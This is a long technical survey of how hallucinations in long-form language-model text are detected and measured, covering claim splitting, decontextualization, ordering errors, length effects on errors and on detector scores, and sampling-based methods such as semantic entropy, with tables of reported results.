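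The rule for combining verdicts partly explains the small gain. False alarms add up within a sentence as they do over a whole document. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently, will reject about 19% of sentences containing four supported claims (1 − 0.95⁴). Splitting gives the checker more chances both to catch real errors and to raise false alarms, so the individual verdicts have to become much more accurate before the sentence verdicts improve. MiniCheck-FT5 also had less to gain than most checkers because its training examples included sentences that were unsupported because of a single fact, which taught it to check all the parts of a sentence at once.

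Both studies start from a tweet or a sentence, so neither shows that a checker can judge a long report in one pass. In the *HalluPeer* experiments, GPT-5.2 was much less accurate on whole peer reviews than on single sentences. Splitting a long document into sentences therefore probably helps, but there is often no benefit in splitting them further.

### What a split can lose

Splitting can also change a text's meaning. For example, a report on a new drug might contain the sentence "In patients over 65, it cut falls by 30%, mainly because they slept better."

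| Careless split | What is missing | Repaired claim |
|---|---|---|
| It cut falls by 30% | What "it" is, and the limit to patients over 65 | The drug cut falls by 30% in patients over 65 |
| They slept better | Who "they" are, and the link to the falls | Better sleep was the main reason why the drug cut falls in patients over 65 |

If the patients did sleep better but fell less for some other reason, the careless split would pass and the repaired one would fail.

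Decontextualization, which rewrites a claim to stand alone, partly fixes this problem, but replacing pronouns with names is often not enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim, from a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker that looks up "Ann Jansson won a medal" may find a page about a different Ann Jansson and accept the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this, but including her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because a page about the right person may not mention them.

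Gunjal and Durrett call a claim "molecular" if it is specific enough to stand alone and adds as little information as possible to do so. They define the second condition by choosing, from all the rewrites that stand alone, the one that the most documents fully support. Nobody can count these documents in practice, so they use GPT-4 Turbo to approximate the choice in two steps. It first checks whether other people or places share the subject's name, then adds a distinguishing detail such as a profession.

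The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The verifier had the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes, and a verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with human annotators and was based on the right person's page.

| Version of the claim | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, not rewritten | 77.5% | 22.4% | 50% |
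| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 81.3% | 31.9% | 57% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 84.3% | 33.6% | 59% |
| Molecular | 81.5% | 38.8% | 60% |

Any rewriting was better than none, but even the molecular version missed most of the unsupported claims. It was about as accurate as the simple prompt, which tended to add too much detail. In a hand check of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular versions added only what was necessary, compared with 16% of the simple ones. An error in unnecessary detail can cause the checker to reject a sound claim. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that 9.6% of claims were at risk of this with the simple prompt and 1.7% with SAFE's.

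In *MiniCheck*, decontextualization (rewriting claims so they make sense on their own) did not improve accuracy, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the collection. Each sentence came with a matching document, so the checker could usually infer who "she" was. According to the paper, this step should matter more when the checker has to search for evidence.

Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter can also hide an error by turning a false statement into a true one, which gives the text credit for a claim it doesn't contain. The paper proposes scoring the splitter on whether its claims together cover the original, whether the original supports each claim, and whether the claims avoid repeating one another. A splitter that returns the text unchanged does well on the first two measures and scores zero on the third.

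### How large a claim should be

Researchers have not agreed on how large an atomic claim should be. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. The sentence about Jansson's medal could be treated as one claim or split into three, about the medal, the event and the year. If only the year is wrong, factual precision is 0% with one claim and 67% with three. Scores from checkers with different splitters are therefore not comparable, even when they use the same evidence and verifier.

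The best claim size also depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and measured several verifiers' confidence when checking them. With retrieved evidence, a Llama model's confidence was highest for single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking had its highest confidence for claims containing four.

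They then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim again, and rewarded it when the verifier became more confident. On Perplexity's claims containing two or four facts, accuracy rose by 0.12 on average. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence also rose, but accuracy did not. For four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, accuracy fell from 0.844 with FActScore's splitting to 0.652 with the trained splitter, while confidence rose from 0.616 to 0.644. Rewarding a splitter for the verifier's confidence can evidently train it to produce claims that the verifier judges confidently but wrongly.

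Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, reward correct verdicts instead. Their splitter works through four steps for each sentence:

1. Find the part of the sentence that evidence could settle.
2. Rewrite it so that it stands alone.
3. List the relations that its meaning depends on, such as cause, time, comparison and negation.
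4. Write the claims so that they preserve those relations.

All four steps take place in one model call. Claimify, a 2025 method by Metropolitansky and Larson, also aims to produce better claims, but Magomere and colleagues count it among the multi-stage pipelines that add cost and delay. For their own method, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first on examples from a much larger model and then with rewards for correct verdicts, correct formatting and well-formed claims, including claims that keep their qualifiers.

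| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 of the final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |

These are averages over six test settings, all with the same verifier. Fewer, fuller claims gave better verdicts than many small ones. The training contributed less than the instructions did, since the same four steps reached 69.2% without training. The lead over VeriScore is only two points, so the main practical lesson is to avoid FActScore's very fine splitting.

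### Errors that lie between claims

A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a woman called Amy, whose partner Mike was violent. She broke up with him and later went out with John. If a summary mentions John first, the violence looks like a reaction to her going out with him, and part of the blame shifts to Amy. A checker that verifies each claim separately will still find it true that Mike was violent and that Amy went out with John.

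To measure this weakness, Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events of each summary in order, a program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary in which each event seemed to follow from the one before. The team set the difficulty by the share of event pairs in the wrong order, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. A story with five events has ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events is enough for the hardest level. Two annotators checked 200 of the altered summaries and found that at least 96% at every level had changed in meaning and at least 98% kept the original events.

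The checkers then had to tell the correct summaries from the altered ones, given the source.

| Checker | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | Atomic claims | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 0.64 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | Claims and the order of events | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, because splitting the text removes the order before checking begins. The same model did better when given the whole summary, though still poorly. None of the judges was among the strongest models available even in 2025, and within one family of models the AUC rose from 0.51 for the smallest to 0.63 for the largest. Current models may therefore do considerably better on whole texts. A stronger verifier would not help FActScore in the same way, because the claims it checks would still lack the order.

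DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, keeps the splitting but adds a check on order. It separates events from descriptions that do not depend on time, verifies both, and then compares the order of the verified events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = *α* × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − *α*) × *S*_d

Here *α* is the share of facts that are events, *S*ₑ and *S*_d are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and *S*ₒ is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a summary contains eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but 30% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. FActScore would give it 100%, while DoveScore would give it 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%. DoveScore improves greatly on FActScore, but the same model did almost as well when it read the whole summary without splitting it, and slightly better at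 the hardest level (0.59 against 0.58).

Another possible remedy is to preserve relations when splitting the text. A splitter like the one Magomere and colleagues trained should produce the claim "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John", which an ordinary verifier can reject. Their published tests measure verdicts on biographies and chat answers, so they do not show whether this would work on reordered stories.

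Mixed-up identities cause a similar problem. A model writing about Dick Hanley the swimmer may include facts about Dick Hanley the footballer, and each fact is true of one of them. In the experiment on shared names, 16.2% of the atomic claims were sound but also matched a namesake's page, and molecular rewriting reduced this to 9.2%. Rewriting helps because it specifies which person each claim is about, so the footballer's page can no longer support a claim about "Dick Hanley, the swimmer".

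Methods that compare repeated answers from the same model can also miss how facts depend on each other if they compare the facts one at a time. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* makes this criticism and proposes a graph-based comparison that takes the surrounding facts into account.

### Where splitting is worth its cost

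The strongest reason for splitting is that it locates errors. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a sentence summarising a broadcast discussion. According to the sentence, some airlines blame the weather and labour disputes, which they say they cannot control, and experts reject the excuse. In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects only the one about labour. A checker that judges the whole sentence can only call it unsupported. Splitting it into four claims shows that only one is wrong, the claim that experts disagree about the weather, so an editor can correct that and leave the rest.

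Splitting also makes a verdict easier to audit. The Germanwings tweet is labeled "true" despite containing a wrong number, but the table of sub-claims shows that number and the sentence that contradicts it. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can see which piece of evidence to dispute. Akhter and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether this helps professional fact-checkers in practice or just gives them more to read.

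Splitting text into claims can also help with retrieval. A sentence that combines several facts may need a different page for each, and a single search may find only one of those pages. *MiniCheck* therefore objects to splitting only when the verifier is comparing a claim with evidence it already has, and accepts that splitting may still be necessary to find it.

If the evidence is already at hand, a checker can judge whole sentences first and split only those that fail. Suppose a document has 200 sentences with three claims each, and the first pass flags 10% of the sentences. Checking every claim would take 600 verdicts. The two-stage method would take 260, with 200 for the sentences and 60 for the claims in the flagged ones. It would miss any error in a sentence that passed the first stage, but judging by the results in *MiniCheck*, splitting every sentence from the start would not reliably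 give better verdicts.

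## Length as a source of errors and as a shortcut for detectors

A longer text contains more claims, and each claim may also be less reliable. Length can also distort tests of detectors, because a program that only flags long answers can appear to recognise hallucinations.

### Longer answers and lower precision

Zhao and colleagues varied only the requested length when they asked GPT-4o for 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words on each of 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They measured factual precision with their own checker, BAFE. On biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

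The four-point drop in precision means that the share of unsupported claims in biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has 8.6 times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one. The extra text accounts for a factor of 5, and the lower precision for a factor of only 1.7.

Some of the decline may come from the checker, BAFE. Longer biographies contain more obscure details, which Wikipedia and a single web search are less likely to confirm, so BAFE may reject more true claims in them.

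### Three explanations

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes. Under error propagation, early mistakes lead to later ones. Under the long-context explanation, the model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. Under facts exhaustion, the model first uses the facts it recalls most reliably, then details it recalls less reliably.

They tested error propagation in two ways. The first was autocorrelation, a measure of whether values in a series resemble earlier values. They turned each biography into a series of *N* claims, with *x*ₜ = 1 if claim *t* was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. For claims *k* places apart,

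*r*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the biography's own error rate. The upper sum runs from *t* = 1 to *N* − *k*, and the lower sum covers all *N* claims. The result was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. Neighbouring atomic claims often come from the same sentence, so even the small value of 0.1 may partly reflect how the text was split.

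For the second test, the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Precision with original opening | Precision with falsified opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

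The false opening did no lasting damage, but a wrong date of birth is a mild test because few other facts about an actor depend on it. A wrong profession might cause more errors.

In a test of the effect of long context, the model wrote two sections in one answer, the first on the person's early life or personal life (100 to 500 words) and the second on their career (200 words). The precision of the career section, the only one scored, was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. After sections on personal life, it rose slightly, from 92.5% to 92.8%. Context therefore had no clear effect over a few hundred words, though it might in a report of 10,000 words.

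The test of facts exhaustion kept the total length fixed. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two, and the researchers combined answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics for every pair tested, which makes exhaustion the best supported of the three explanations.

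One of the paper's examples fits this explanation less well. In a 200-word text on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly stated that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, although its 100-word version dated his term from February 2010. Since the model could produce a different date, the error looks more like unreliable recall than a missing fact.

### Evidence that errors do spread

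Error propagation plays a larger part in some other tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as logic, code and multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). A program had every correct entry in advance, so the results did not depend on a fallible checker.

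When the researchers corrupted parts of an answer in progress, the model made more mistakes in the rest of it. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered more than the accuracy of the nearest entries. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew longer, but only up to a limit. These findings are compatible with the biography experiment, because one false date soon becomes a tiny share of the preceding text.

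Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a wrong fact was followed by further claims, replaced that fact with the correct one, and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being correct. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. For an editor, correcting the first error is not enough, since nearly half of the repaired answers still had a later error.

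Errors can also cluster without causing one another. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 small models five related questions, either in a single prompt or one at a time. In the combined prompt, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Correct and wrong answers also came in streaks, with accuracy at 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones.

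The researchers interpret the streaks as a sign that each error makes another more likely, and each correct answer does the same for correct answers. But half of the 600 topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. A model would tend to get several answers right on a famous topic and several wrong on an obscure one, even if no answer affected the next. The autocorrelation formula subtracts each text's own error rate, which removes this difference and may be why Zhao and colleagues found so little propagation.

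The fall from the first question to the fifth may have a similar cause. If position alone explained it, models should score about 51% on the same questions when asked them one at a time. Most scored between 30% and 50%, which suggests that the later questions were also harder.

### Where errors fall in a long text

If errors were concentrated at the end of a text, a reader with little time could check that part first. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in summaries of up to 2,000 words. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how strongly the source supported the claims in each part. The table gives the scores for two models summarising Wikipedia text of about 7,000 tokens.

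| Part of the summary | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Last | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Across eight source lengths, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four. Mistral's last fifth ranged from about 5 points below that average to 2 points above it. Yang and colleagues link the difference to attention, the weights that set how much each earlier word influences the next. As summaries grew, most of the models gave more weight to their own text and less to the source, but Mistral did not. This correlation across a handful of models doesn't establish the cause.

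The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with individual source sentences and keeps the best match, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several parts of the source can score badly. In a separate comparison on news articles, scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's kept falling. This suggests that not all summaries get worse towards the end, but Llama's scores may also fall because it writes more concluding sentences than people do.

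One fairly effective remedy was to have Llama summarise the source in pieces and then merge the partial summaries, which shrank the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0.

Contradictions in fiction by newer models don't clearly cluster at the end. *Lost in Stories* (2026) located contradictions in long stories by eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the facts that were later contradicted first appeared 15–30% of the way through, and the contradictions appeared 40–60% of the way through, so a reader can't safely check only the last pages. These averages don't show that the middle is especially risky, because contradictions spread evenly over a story would also average near the middle.

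### Length as a rival to elaborate detectors

Long answers are often more likely to contain a hallucination somewhere, so length can serve as a crude detector. In one collection examined in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. This can happen even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If 73% of short responses are free of errors, responses with six times as many independent claims would be free of errors only 15% of the time (0.73⁶).

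*HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of AI answers about chest X-rays, found that length alone predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.78. More than 97% of the longest fifth of answers contained a hallucination. On narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short, the AUC was only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

Across different models, longer answers can instead go with better results. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to meet all the grading criteria more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The models' ability probably explains this better than length does. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,320 words.

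*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared answer length with published detectors. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each of three collections, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers were correct. The detectors included semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning; perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words; and Eigenscore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary between answers. The simple alternatives used only the length of one answer, or the average or spread of lengths over several answers to the same question.

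| Detector | AUC for Llama | AUC for Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Average length beat perplexity and Eigenscore on Mistral's answers but beat neither on Llama's. Semantic entropy beat all three length measures for both models, though it beat the best of them by only about two points. The spread of lengths was the best length measure for Llama but the worst for Mistral. A new detector should therefore beat length as a baseline, but length itself is a poor detector to rely on.

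Some of the elaborate methods may be measuring length indirectly. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. However, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found no recurring dependence on length among the uncertainty scores it tested, even though the long responses in its data contained far more hallucinations.

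### When the labels depend on length

Faulty labels can make the problem worse. Many earlier studies decided whether an answer was correct using ROUGE-L, which counts the words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference has *m* words, the answer has *n* words and they share *L*, the score is

ROUGE-L F1 = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

A common rule labels any answer that scores below 0.3 a hallucination. If the reference is "Alexander Graham Bell", a 40-word answer that includes the full name scores 6/43, or 0.14, and is labeled a hallucination. With a three-word reference, every answer longer than 17 words gets this label, however accurate it is. A detector that responds to length will then match the labels and receive a high score.

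When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE labels with GPT-4o mini's verdicts, perplexity's AUC for Mistral on one collection fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score; relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%. The paper also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. With ROUGE labels, the AUC on the same collection rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions.

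Document length is least useful to someone checking a single report. All the claims in the report share the same document length, so a detector that relies on it cannot identify which ones are wrong.

### Changing the final answer

Detectors can take another shortcut when they judge reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer. A detector may seem to assess the reasoning when it only checks whether repeated attempts end with the same answer. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) used two tests to tell which of these a detector was doing. In FORCE, they replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged. In REMOVE, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. Each response kept its original label, so a trace that had ended in a wrong answer still counted as wrong.

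They ran eight detectors on ten traces per question, using five models and four benchmarks. These results are for Gemma 3 27B on two of the benchmarks, with AUC under FORCE first and REMOVE second.

| Detector | What it uses | Tracking swapped objects | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Consistency of reasoning and answers | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.59 |
| Semantic negentropy | Agreement in meaning | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
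| Cosine similarity | Similarity of whole responses | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| TRACT | Style, structure and shared words | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |

RACE changed the most. Its AUC on the science questions under FORCE was 0.24, so it usually ranked sound reasoning as more suspect than faulty reasoning. Semantic negentropy, a variant of semantic entropy, fell to chance level under FORCE for every model and benchmark, because it measures disagreement between final answers and under FORCE they are all the same. Agreement between answers is still a legitimate clue to whether an answer is right.

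TRACT, the researchers' own detector, passes the tests largely by design, because it removes the steps that announce the answer before it calculates anything. The more meaningful result is that it could still reach 0.77 and 0.74 without access to the final answer. It did not always score this high, and got 0.45 for Amazon's Nova Pro on the object-tracking task.

Five of TRACT's eleven features measure length, such as the number of words per step or the number of steps in the longest trace. A detector can therefore pass both tests and still depend partly on length. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also limited the tests to questions with a single correct answer, whereas a research report has no final answer to replace or remove.

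### Scoring within bands of equal length

A direct way to control for length is to sort texts into narrow length bands and calculate AUC separately in each. Suppose a test contains 100 short answers, 10 of them hallucinated, and 100 long answers, 60 of them hallucinated. A "detector" that flags every long answer and no short ones has an AUC of 0.77 on the whole set. Within each band, it gives every answer the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A detector that recognises hallucinations would keep most of its advantage within each band.

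*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) ran this check on tool calls, the structured commands an AI agent sends to other software. A call counted as hallucinated if the agent filled in a detail the user had never given, such as a flight date. The paper's Latent Critic reads the internal state of the model that writes the call, while an external judge of similar size reads only the text.

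| Length of the call in characters | Share hallucinated | AUC of Latent Critic | AUC of external judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 292 or more (the longest tenth) | 65% | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.11 |

The first four rows each hold a quarter of the calls, and the last row repeats the longest calls from the fourth. Longer calls were more often hallucinated, so a detector could have used length to improve its score on the full set. The Critic's AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 in all four quarters, which is good evidence that it was detecting something other than length. However, the longest calls in the fourth quarter are nearly five times as long as the shortest, so length could still have helped there.

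The longest tenth contains only 31 calls, about 20 hallucinated and 11 sound. The Critic's lower score of 0.87 may mean that detection gets harder with length, or it may be chance. The sample is also too small to show which detector is better on the longest calls. Even 853 characters is only about 140 words, so the table shows a good way to test detectors but not how either would perform on a long document.

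For long documents, a stricter control compares claims only with other claims in the same text, which holds length and subject constant. Amit and colleagues distinguish the resulting score from the usual one, which pools claims from all texts. A detector can do well on the pooled score by rating every claim in easy texts as likely correct and every claim in hard texts as likely wrong, without finding the errors in either. In their tests, the models' raw confidence often failed to separate correct from incorrect individual entries, such as single numbers in a matrix, even where it could still rank whole lines.

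## Comparing repeated answers from the same model

A language model picks each word at random from likely candidates. If its training text stated a fact often, one answer usually has most of the probability, so the model gives it nearly every time. If the model never learned the fact, the probability spreads over many answers that would fit the sentence, so asking again often produces a different one.

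In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term "confabulations" for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details, such as the random seed. In their example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

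### Semantic entropy on a short question

Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between meanings instead. The user samples, say, ten answers, and a model puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

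semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose ten answers to the sotorasib question fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 (ln 10) if all ten differed. This discrete version needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its words and performs about as well.

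Across 30 combinations of models and tasks with one-sentence answers, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The grouping step can cause false alarms. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and marked the model as uncertain.

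### Why a page of text needs another method

Suppose a model writes ten biographies of the same chemist, each with 50 claims. Two biographies belong in the same group only if each entails every claim in the other, so they go in separate groups if one mentions a brother and the other doesn't. All ten therefore end up in separate groups, and the entropy is 2.30 whether the claims are true or invented.

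Regenerating one sentence at a time does not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the new sentence may describe the person's family on one attempt and their profession on the next. This variation reflects uncertainty about what to mention next and is weak evidence about whether the facts are right.

The remedies score each claim separately. Bouchard and colleagues sort these methods into four families. In the formulas below, *s* is a claim from the original answer, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the other samples, and *c*(*s*) is the claim's confidence score, with low values marking suspect claims.

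The simplest method checks how far each complete sample entails the claim:

*c*(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *p*ₑ(*y*ⱼ, *s*).

Here *p*ₑ is a small model's estimate of the probability that sample *y*ⱼ entails the claim. Suppose the claim is that the chemist studied in Leipzig. Four of ten samples support it, one has Vienna instead, and five don't mention her studies. If the estimates are all close to 0 or 1, the score is about 0.4. A lenient variant counts every sample that doesn't contradict the claim and gives 0.9. The strict version did better for every model and dataset in the comparison, which suggests that details a model usually leaves out are more likely to be wrong.

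A second method splits the other samples into claims too, and compares *s* with its nearest match in each:

*c*(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ max *η*(*s*′, *s*), taking the maximum over all claims *s*′ in *y*ⱼ.

The function *η* measures agreement, for example by entailment or similarity of wording. Entailment models compare two short texts more easily than a claim and a page, but using short texts requires many more comparisons.

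The third method turns the claim into a question and asks the model again. If *a*₀ is one answer and *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the others, then

*c*(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ *η*(*a*₀, *a*ⱼ).

The long form of semantic entropy is a method of this kind that uses entropy instead of average agreement. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The score was the entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. The method had a higher AUC than two methods that asked GPT-4 to judge the claim. The biographies were only about 440 characters long, or roughly 70 words.

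Graph methods pool all the distinct claims from all the samples and draw a link wherever a sample entails a claim. They then measure how central each claim is. One such measure is closeness:

*c*(*s*) = (*m* + 2(|*S*| − 1)) / Σ dist(*s*, *v*).

|*S*| is the number of distinct claims, and dist(*s*, *v*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *s* to another claim or sample *v*. The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, with one step to every sample and two to every other claim. A claim that every sample entails therefore scores 1, and a claim from a single sample scores less. Simply counting a claim's links is equivalent to the first method.

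### The cost for a text with 50 claims

The table is for a 50-claim text and uses Bouchard and colleagues' settings, which are either ten extra samples or one question per claim with six answers each. It leaves out the call that wrote the original text.

| Method | Calls to a language model | Comparisons of two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 11 | 500 |
| Claim against nearest claims | 21 | 25,000 |
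| Claim turned into a question | 351 | 250 |
| Graph of claims and samples | 31 | About 1,500 |

The first method needs ten calls for the samples and one to split the original text. The question method needs seven calls per claim, one to write the question and six to answer it. The graph method also splits and merges the claims of every sample, which produced about three times as many distinct claims as the original answer. The nearest-claim method needs so many comparisons that the researchers did not run it, and they tested matching only on sentences.

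More than five samples brought almost no improvement, so the first method could manage with six calls and 250 comparisons.

### The simple score holds up

The comparison covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 short texts on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each claim or sentence by checking it against the subject's Wikipedia article. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method, averaged over the five models.

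| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim in a graph | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claim turned into a question | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sentence against whole samples | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sentence against nearest sentences | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Sentence turned into a question | 0.67 | 0.59 |

For claims, the simple entailment score was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph methods only roughly matched it, even though picking the best version of each method afterwards slightly favored them, since they had five versions and the simple score had three.

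Claims worked better than sentences, partly because a sentence with one wrong detail can still get support for everything else in it. The question method was the exception. From the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model may produce the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so different answers can all be right. A sentence that lists all her professions leads to a better question.

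Three features of the test limit what it shows about long documents. The answers averaged only 80 to 156 words. The labels rely on the subject's Wikipedia page, as FActScore does. And each AUC pools claims from all the texts, so it may overstate how well a method finds the errors within a single text.

Semantic entropy did much better in *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which adapted it to 7,407 claims from longer answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its AUC was 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.54 to 0.63 for claims in the Bouchard comparison. *SeSE* used GPT-5 mini to judge entailment, while the Bouchard comparison used a small specialised model, but the models tested and the questions also differed, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The paper's own method, which looks for nested clusters in the graph of claims and samples, scored 0.01 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy.

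### Deleting doubtful claims

Uncertainty-aware decoding uses the scores to edit the text. A program deletes the claims that score below a threshold, and a language model rewrites the text from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

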